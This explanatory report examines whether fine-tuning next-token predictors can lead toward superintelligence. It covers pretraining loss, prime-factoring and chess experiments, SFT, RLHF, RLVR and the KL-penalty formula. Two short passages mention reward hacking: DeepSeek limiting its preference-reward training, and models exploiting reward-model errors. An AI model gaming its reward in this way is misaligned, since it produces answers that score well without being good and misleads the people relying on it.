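# Can Fine-Tuning a Next-Token Predictor Lead Toward Superintelligence?

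## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeatedly picking a word or piece according to these probabilities. Developers first train the model to continue a very large body of existing text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. This further training is called fine-tuning.

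Some people expect this method, or something close to it, to lead to machines that outdo humans at nearly every kind of mental work. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think such machines may arrive as soon as 2027. Sceptics reply that fine-tuning cannot change what a language model is. They argue that the model completes sequences and that nothing in it bears on whether the completed text is true, so more fine-tuning will produce better completions but never a superior intellect. Their reply relies on several technical terms, the most basic of which is "token".

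### Tokens, probabilities and the pretraining loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model works with, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A next-token predictor, also called a sequence-completion model, takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token, with the probabilities adding up to one.

A model that does this one token at a time also gives a probability to a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For three tokens:

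P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the text is "Snow is white" and each word is one token. If the model gives "Snow" a probability of 1/1024 as the first word, "is" a probability of 1/4 given "Snow", and "white" a probability of 1/2 given "Snow is", then the whole text has a probability of 1/1024 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8192. The probability of a novel is calculated the same way, with many more factors.

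The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicted the text it was trained on. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text, averaged over all the tokens. Using base-2 logarithms gives the loss in bits. In the example, "Snow" has a loss of 10 bits, "is" 2 and "white" 1, for a total of 13 bits and an average of about 4.3 bits per token. If the model had given "white" a probability of only 1/8, that token's loss would have been 3 bits and the average 5. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to lower the average loss over the whole text. The trained model, before any fine-tuning, is called the base model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, and contrasts this with a table of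 canned completions.

The snow example also shows where the worry about truth comes from. The loss compares the model's probabilities with the next token in a document, so the colour of snow affects the loss only through what people have written about it. If a document reads "Snow is black", the loss falls when the model gives "black" a higher probability.

### Fine-tuning and the system around the model

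Fine-tuning means any further training that changes the base model's weights. Three kinds matter here:

- Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, trains the model on worked examples: an instruction paired with a good response.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that an automatic check accepts. Such a check, called a verifier, may be a unit test for a program, an answer key or a proof checker.

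The two reinforcement methods score the model's answer instead of comparing its output with a text, and this difference matters for the fine-tuning formulas. Researchers who use these methods call the model's output probabilities a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to write or do next. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the common picture of it as a thin filter over an untouched core.

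A base or fine-tuned model returns probabilities, so another program has to pick a token, add it to the sequence and run the model again. Commercial products also add search engines, calculators, stored notes, filters and sometimes other models. In this report, "system" means the model together with the program that runs it and any such additions. These other parts can affect performance. GeneGPT, one of Lin's examples, connected a language model called Codex to public genetics databases without changing the model itself. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

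### The argument in five premises

In its full form the sceptical argument has five premises:

1. A base model only predicts tokens.
2. Fine-tuning leaves it a token predictor.
3. A token predictor has no concept of truth.
4. Superintelligence needs a concept of truth.
5. Nothing built around the model, or out of it, makes up the lack.

The argument concludes that fine-tuning a sequence-completion model cannot move it toward superintelligence. This conclusion is called the negative answer. According to premises 1 to 3, the fine-tuned model lacks something. Premise 4 is that this lack prevents progress toward superintelligence, and premise 5 rules out workarounds.

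Premises 1 to 3 connect only if "token predictor" means the same thing in each, and the phrase has at least three meanings. It can describe the format of the output. Every model of this kind returns probabilities over tokens, before and after fine-tuning, so premises 1 and 2 are true in this sense. But we can infer little about a model's inner workings from the format alone, so premise 3 needs a separate argument. The phrase can also describe the goal of training. In that sense, premise 2 becomes doubtful once developers train on rewards, because the goal is no longer to match a text. Finally, the phrase can describe the model's inner workings, in which case the "only" in premise 1 is an empirical claim about what a network has learned.

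That last claim is far from obvious. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a capable pretrained model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens follow which, a simulator of human writers, an agent with its own aims, and a predictive model of the world. Any of the nine could produce the same probabilities. Lin accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism and objects only to treating it as a complete account of what the systems can do.

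Premise 3 gives the argument its force. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood in the sense that people do. Hubinger and colleagues, who think such models may become highly capable, offer an analogy that helps the sceptic. They treat the process that gathers training text as a camera pointed at the world. A program that predicts the picture from a camera in a vault will predict a diamond if the diamond is going to stay there, but also if a thief is going to take it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens. The program predicts the observation, which can be the same even when the facts differ. But Hubinger and colleagues also argue that predicting the camera's picture well requires some model of the world outside it, including the parts the camera never shows. The analogy therefore supports the claim that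 the model's output is a prediction of observations, but leaves open whether something inside the model varies reliably with what is true. That weaker property, truth-tracking, does not require a concept of truth, and a defender of premise 4 has to explain why it would not be enough.

### What counts as superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats every human at only one game doesn't qualify. The definition concerns performance and doesn't mention concepts, understanding or the method of training. Premise 4 is therefore not part of the definition, and has to be defended as a claim about what high performance across all those domains requires.

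Bostrom's definition sets a single threshold, but measuring progress toward it requires a scale, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed more than one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This corresponds to the "Competent" level in an earlier five-level scale by Morris and colleagues. The top level of that scale compares a machine with individual experts, but Genewein and colleagues set artificial superintelligence (ASI) much higher, comparing it with large groups of experts. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. By this standard, a program like AlphaGo, which is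 superhuman only at the board game Go, is not an ASI, but millions of copies of one model working in parallel could together count as one.

Behind the scale stands a formal measure, due to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the paper's co-authors. It scores an agent π by its performance over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not apply it literally. They use it to make sense of a continuum that runs from human-level AGI through ASI to a theoretical maximum, which no real computer can reach. If intelligence forms such a continuum, a system can move toward superintelligence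 while still far short of it. To rule out that movement, a missing ingredient would have to stop the system from advancing further, whereas Premises 1 to 4 as they stand imply only that the model will not reach superintelligence.

### Three questions, and what "toward" means in each

The negative answer can deny three different things, and evidence against one denial may leave the others standing.

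The model question asks whether the language model itself could become superintelligent through further training. In a weak sense of "toward", any higher test score is a step toward superintelligence, and hardly anyone disputes that fine-tuning can lead toward it in that sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that both sides of the debate expect scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, to keep rising, and separates whether the current trend continues from whether it leads to the right destination. The two sides disagree about whether the gains carry over to new kinds of problems. A useful sense of "toward" therefore requires ability that grows across many domains, including unfamiliar ones, under a kind of training that has no known limit short of superintelligence.

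The system question is whether something built on the model could be superintelligent. Here "toward" refers to the performance of the whole system, and the model's weights need not change. Premises 1 to 3 could all be correct and the answer could still be yes, if a verifier or a database supplied what the model lacks. Lin cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples. FunSearch paired a pretrained language model with a program that scored its proposals, and found new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, a similar search, matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. Lin adds that the method is strongest where explicit criteria exist for checking an answer and weaker where people dispute the criteria, a limit that sceptics can use.

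The successor question is whether the model could help produce something else that is superintelligent, perhaps with a quite different design. "Toward" then means making that outcome more likely or bringing it about sooner. The model must do a substantial part of the research that people would otherwise have to do. Some help is not enough, since word processors also help researchers. The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that the AI laboratories can build superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which correspond fairly well to the three questions. Scaling up current methods belongs to the model question, and large collectives of AI agents belong to the system question. A change of paradigm and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, mostly concern successors.

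Speed is a separate matter in all three. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly reach superintelligence and then transform the world. He points out that each of these claims combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale. The negative answer denies the direction, so someone who expects fine-tuned language models to lead to superintelligence in sixty years rejects it just as firmly as someone who expects this next year.

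### How widely researchers share the doubt

Surveys show that doubt about current methods is common among AI researchers, though none of the main surveys included a question about the negative answer itself. The most relevant figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, in which 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey received 475 responses from the society's community, about a fifth of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research environment.

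The 76% may describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. The question was about scaling up all current approaches, so a respondent could doubt that scale suffices and still think that language models will form part of the eventual machine or help to design it. Many of the doubters may have been doubting only the model on its own. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logical formulas, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That view is compatible with a yes to the system question.

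*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, with 4,260 responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers. Of these respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. This is compatible with the AAAI panel's result, because a researcher can believe both that AGI will come one day and that today's methods will not bring it. The survey did not define AGI, its response rate was 7.6%, and the answers date from June and July 2024, before most of the AAAI panel's work.

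The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, the survey defined AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If it does come, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. This definition is less demanding than Bostrom's, and the forecast does not specify which methods would meet it.

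The same survey gives a reason not to rely too heavily on experts' predicted dates. Panelists forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

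## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

The argument that fine-tuning can't lead toward superintelligence depends heavily on what the base model can already do. If a base model can be no better than the people who wrote its training text, any ability beyond theirs has to come from later training or from the surrounding system. But "it only predicts tokens" is a weak reason to expect a limit if pretraining alone can take a model past those writers.

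### The case for a ceiling

The pretraining loss has a best possible value. Let Q be the distribution that the training text comes from and P the model's distribution. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q ‖ P)

The entropy H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q ‖ P) measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Training therefore pushes the model toward Q, the distribution of human-written text.

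The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that predicting human text puts a ceiling on a model's ability. Web text contains no superintelligent behaviour, so a model that fits it better behaves more like the people who wrote it. A model might overshoot for a while, as children say "goed" before they learn "went", but more training would correct this. Suppose a base model had worked out how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and a user typed "The solution to alignment is". On the web, those words come from people who don't have the solution, so the accurate continuation is that nobody has found it. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 helps little, because the pages on today's web that look like that are mostly discussions of prompting and eccentric forum posts.

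*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* considers whether language models could set off explosive self-improvement ("foom"). It argues that a very large model could portray a person of average intelligence better than any novelist or actor, but the person portrayed would still be average. The essay makes an exception for text such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, which groups write by arguing, checking and revising. A model that predicts this text well would write in one pass what took the groups many drafts, which no human writer can do. According to the essay, this gain would probably run out.

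*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes the idea of matching the text precise with a theorem about recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. Under the theorem, minimising the next-token loss yields a model whose output no checker of limited size can reliably distinguish from the training text by looking at a stretch of k tokens. Matching the text this closely can require a lot of the model, although a sceptic can read this as a ceiling, since perfect training would produce more of the same. If the training text consists of correct calculations that a small program can check, the model has to produce correct calculations too.

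### Writing a text and predicting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that predicting human text does not limit a model to human ability, and that the belief that it does comes from confusing predictors with imitators. An imitator only has to produce text that looks human, while a predictor has to give a high probability to what a particular writer actually wrote, which can take more ability than writing it did.

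Yudkowsky's example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Making a line of such a list is easy. Take the primes 211 and 307:

211 × 300 = 63,300

211 × 7 = 1,477

63,300 + 1,477 = 64,777

The author then prints "64777, 211, 307", with the product first. A model reading from left to right sees 64777 and has to predict 211. Anyone who tries the primes in order will reject 46 of them, from 2 to 199, before reaching 211. A model that cannot factor, and spreads its probability evenly over the 143 three-digit primes, has a loss of about 7.2 bits on that factor, while a model that can factor has a loss close to zero. Once 211 is on the page, predicting 307 takes only a division.

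The gap between multiplying primes and factoring their product widens quickly as the primes get longer. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, while widely used forms of encryption rely on nobody being able to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Cao and Vempala use a similar example to show a limit of language models. A program that picks the primes first can easily generate lines that give the product before the primes, but if factoring is as hard as most experts believe, a left-to-right predictor of any fixed size will fail once the numbers are long enough. A predictor with skills that no writer of the text had would therefore reach a lower loss than one limited to human ability.

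Lists of primes are rare, but *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a more natural case, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors facing a new disease that none of them understands write case histories that only record what happens to their patients. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text, but a model that keeps getting better at such predictions ends up with something like a theory of the disease. The text contains information about the world that its writers never worked out.

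Millidge replies to such arguments that records alone often fit many explanations. Scientists choose between them by running experiments, which a model trained on a fixed body of text can't do. Even a perfect reasoner who had read all the case histories might be left with several theories of the disease and no way to decide between them.

### What the loss rewards and what a model learns

The examples of the primes and the doctors show what the loss would reward in the limit, but not what a trained model will learn, and several of Yudkowsky's readers objected on this point. One of them imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random, without learning anything about encryption.

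Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) tested the prime-number example in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. They generated 100 million strings, each with two primes below 100,000 and their product, and trained two copies of GPT-2 Medium (about 405 million weights), one reading the strings forwards, from primes to product, and the other backwards. The forward model partly learned to multiply, reducing the uncertainty about the product from 25 bits to about 6.6. The backward model had to predict the larger factor from the product, and it reduced the uncertainty of about 13 bits by less than one bit. Once it also had that factor, it predicted the other one almost perfectly.

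These numbers are small enough that a laptop can factor any of them immediately by trying the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The loss rewarded factoring, and factoring was feasible, but the model did not learn to do it.

Other experiments gave more support to Yudkowsky's side. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the murderer's name just before the text reveals it must have inferred it from the evidence. The mystery's author may not have made that inference, having chosen the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards.

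Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this. Each training text began with a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, with the entries for some symbols removed. The rest of the text was a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using the complete table. The program that generated the data only had to look up probabilities, but the trained model learned both to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence as it went along. Its loss reached the theoretical minimum for doing both. In a harder version, the program passed the hidden information through a scrambling rule. Models learned to infer that information too, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

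Predictors can therefore learn inferences that the source of their data never made, provided those inferences require little enough computation for training to find them. It is an open question whether the inferences that matter for superintelligence meet this condition.

*Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels. Larger versions predicted better, but the improvement was several times greater for strong players than for weak ones. Weak players' moves contain a lot of noise, which extra capacity can't predict. In chess, at least, a bigger model mainly gets better at predicting good play, which bears on the worry that an able model would use its ability to portray average people.

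### Asking for a wiser writer

A model may be able to infer more than the writers of its training text knew and still write just as they did. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes, and who makes those mistakes on stage even though she is less error-prone than the person she plays. Anyone who wants to use ability that the model's writing doesn't show has to find a way to elicit it.

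In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested that a user could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but a model that predicts ordinary people well has learned something about how their thoughts and ideas lead to what they do. Sutskever expected the model to be able to extrapolate from them to a decent degree, though not without limit.

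*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that some differences between people are much easier to extrapolate than others. It is easy to predict that a smarter person would solve the same problems faster, make fewer mistakes and have a larger vocabulary. It is harder to predict which problems such a person could solve that nobody in the training data could, or how several new abilities would combine, and hardest to predict what a whole society of such people would discover and teach one another. The essay's humorous example is Hollywood, where characters introduced as geniuses make predictable blunders because less gifted people wrote their lines. It guesses that a model trained on text by people with IQs of up to about 160 could extrapolate to 180, perhaps to 220, and accepts 240 for the sake of argument.

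Those figures are guesses, and IQ is a poor scale for anything so far from the people it was designed to measure. The reasoning behind the figures is stronger. Ordinary people wrote the wise characters in existing text, so a model asked for wisdom may produce an ordinary person's idea of it. Sutskever's reply makes it plausible that a model could go some way beyond the best writers, but it doesn't establish how far.

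### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because ratings measure the skill of both the players and the model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several models of 50 million weights to predict, one character at a time, the text of human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no rules, board images or player ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

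The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely options. Sampling at temperature T raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, then rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and as T approaches zero the probability of picking the most likely option approaches one.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, but at a temperature of 1 neither surpassed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

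A short proof explains why the temperature matters. Suppose k players are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and let R be the average quality of a player's moves. A model that has matched the data perfectly plays each move as often as the players do between them, so its quality is their average:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

An average can't exceed its largest member, so under these assumptions pure imitation never beats the best player, which is the exact form of the ceiling argument. Lowering the temperature removes this limit by turning the average into a vote, in which the model favors the move with the most support among the players.

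Suppose 30% of players find the best move in a position and the other 70% split evenly among seven bad moves, 10% each. At T = 1, the model plays the best move 30% of the time. At T = 0.5, it squares the probabilities, giving 0.09 for the best move and 0.01 for each bad one, so it plays the best move 0.09/0.16, or 56%, of the time. Near T = 0, it plays the best move every time, even though most of the players it learned from would choose a bad one. This works because the players' mistakes were independent, so no single bad move was as common as the best one.

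Voting removes errors that differ between people, but it reinforces the errors they share. Suppose that 50% of the players fall into the same trap, 30% find the best move and the rest are split between two other moves. At T = 0.5 the share of the best move falls from 30% to 25%, and near T = 0 the model plays the trap move almost every time.

This may also explain why the model trained on players rated below 1500 failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves than in the games with lower rating caps. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The weaker players' games largely lack the stronger player's knowledge, so voting cannot recover it. They warn against reading their result as evidence that a model can devise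 solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Later chess models support the same conclusion. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model of 210 million weights on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or more and had it always play its top move. It scored 1837 against Stockfish, and 1890 after further training on games by players rated at least 2200. These scores are on Stockfish's own scale, so they can't be compared with the players' ratings, but training on games by much stronger players brought only a modest gain. Badanin contrasts this model with an earlier one of 270 million weights that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves. The earlier model, which also played without search, is far stronger and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895. A network of roughly this size can evidently learn to play much better chess than it does from human games.

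### Beyond voting

Voting is only one way to outdo a group. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing so, using invented facts that a model could not already have learned. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs that mixed true and false facts, and GPT-2, a small language model, learned to predict their text.

When the experts made independent errors, the model outperformed them at low temperature, even more clearly than in chess. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to theirs.

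Real misconceptions are often widespread, so Abreu and colleagues also studied specialists. A lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, and is more often right about it. If people write mostly about what they know, the text on each subject comes mainly from those who understand it, and a model can combine their knowledge. This setting drops the averaging proof's assumption that every source is equally likely to speak on every question. Experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could together produce a model with nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their subjects. A model can therefore be right even where most people hold a misconception, if those people seldom write about the subject.

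In the most demanding test, the model had to give answers that no expert knew. One expert might know where a person was born and another which language people speak there, and the model had to combine these facts. A larger model, with a billion weights, got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. So a model can produce correct answers that none of its sources had, though here it did so unreliably and by joining two facts already in the text.

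Abreu and colleagues leave out skill discovery, their term for acquiring an ability that the sources don't have and that can't be assembled from what they know. A superintelligence would need to do a great deal of this. It would also have to overcome errors that everyone shares, including specialists. Neither taking a vote nor choosing better sources can correct these errors. Catching them requires a check that doesn't depend on human opinion, such as the automatic verifiers used in some reinforcement learning.

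## What fine-tuning changes in a next-token predictor

Fine-tuning lets developers add a check of this kind, but according to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, the model remains a token predictor whatever they train it on. This premise is easier to test than the others because each fine-tuning method has an explicit objective that anyone can compare with the pretraining loss. The premise also matters more than it used to because, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), much of the effort in developing language models has moved to post-training as pretraining data has become increasingly saturated.

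### Supervised fine-tuning

Base models are poor at answering questions because the words after a question in ordinary documents are often not its answer. The journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrated this with GPT-2 in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. The base model treated the words "who was the president in 1880" as part of a sentence and invented details of a political career. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters.

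Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with worked examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those responses token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the text changes, from web pages to contractors' answers. After this stage, the model is therefore still a token predictor in its goal as well as its output format. The ceiling argument applies here too, with the contractors in place of the web's writers.

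Even so, people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving after its predictions had started to get worse. The model was already overfitting after one pass through the training examples, as measured by its loss on examples held back from training. But further passes kept raising the ratings, and OpenAI made 16 passes in all.

### Rewards from people and from automatic checks

RLHF starts from comparisons. For its 33,000 or so prompts, OpenAI showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time and had them rank the answers. It used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. When people preferred answer w to answer l, the reward model's loss on that pair is:

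loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 1 in reward therefore corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 to a 95% chance. OpenAI built the reward model from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. It removed the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into scores for tokens, and trained the rest to return a reward. The reward model started with weights learned by predicting tokens but doesn't output tokens, which is another reason not to infer much from output format.

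In the last stage, the language model wrote its own answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whether a token's probability rose or fell now depended on the score of the whole answer.

The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which has the same architecture. The training also made the model worse at some older tasks, including reading-comprehension tests and translation from French, so it had altered weights that those skills relied on. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original next-token training back in. The final InstructGPT models were therefore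 trained both to maximize reward and to predict the next token.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, explains that the method keeps the RLHF procedure but replaces the reward model with a verifier. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual formal description, in which each token is an action, the text so far is the situation in which the model acts, and the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.

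An unusually pure case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, with no worked examples in between. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final answers with known solutions or ran the code on test cases. It also gave a reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

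advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. R1-Zero had no human solutions to imitate at this stage, yet over 10,400 training steps its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about whether such training adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

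A chess comparison by Garrin McGoldrick (cited in Downes, 2026) illustrates the change of goal. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another chooses the move with the best chance of winning, and learned partly from games it generated itself. Both return a next move, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

Commercial models usually combine the methods. DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, first on worked examples, then with RLVR, then with more supervised fine-tuning, and finally with a mixture of verifier and preference rewards. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good.

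### How reward changes the probabilities

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, called the reference model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a complete answer y, and π(y) the probability that the new model gives it. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

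The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the reference model, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a term λ × (Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β × (log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + λ = 0

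Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns the constant into a scaling factor:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Suppose a question has one true answer, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.1, and one popular false answer, to which it gives 0.9. A verifier gives the true answer a reward of 1 and the false one 0. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for the true answer is exp(2), or about 7.4, and its new probability is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9), or about 0.45. A lower β makes departures cheaper:

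| Starting probability of the true answer | β | Multiplier | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 |

Voting fails in the second row, since a sampling temperature of 0.5 would cut the true answer's share from 10% to about 1%. The reward comes from outside the model, so training on it can raise that share even when most samples are wrong.

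The third row supports the sceptic, because the multiplier is just as large but an answer that starts at one in a million remains very unlikely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A strong prior against an answer takes strong evidence to overcome. They also point out that sampling can imitate this kind of training. In the second row, a program could draw answers from the reference model without changing its weights, then keep every true answer and one in 148 false ones. About 94% of the answers it kept would be true. If that were all fine-tuning did, it would be fair to call the result the old predictor plus a filter.

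But the filter needs a verifier for every new question. A fine-tuned model can answer new questions without one because all its answers depend on the same weights, so training on some questions changes its answers to others. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't describe this kind of generalisation.

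The penalty is also weaker in practice than the table suggests. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Each replacement lets the probabilities move again from their current values. With β = 0.2, an answer with an initial probability of one in a million would reach about 0.015% after one full round of training, 2% after two and 77% after three. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

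A bigger obstacle to learning rare answers is that the model seldom produces them. If none of R1-Zero's 16 attempts at a question is correct, they all get the same accuracy reward and comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one of every 62,500 groups of 16 attempts. DeepSeek's run processed about 333,000 groups, so even if every question had an answer this rare, the verifier would have rewarded a correct one only about five times. A model can overcome this if practice on easier questions makes the harder answers more likely, which again depends on how it generalises.

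Removing the penalty altogether would not be a good solution, because the model that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie, as Korbak and colleagues show. This happens even when the reward is perfect, and a model that can write only one poem is of little use, however good the poem is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that when the reward is imperfect, the model can settle on a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

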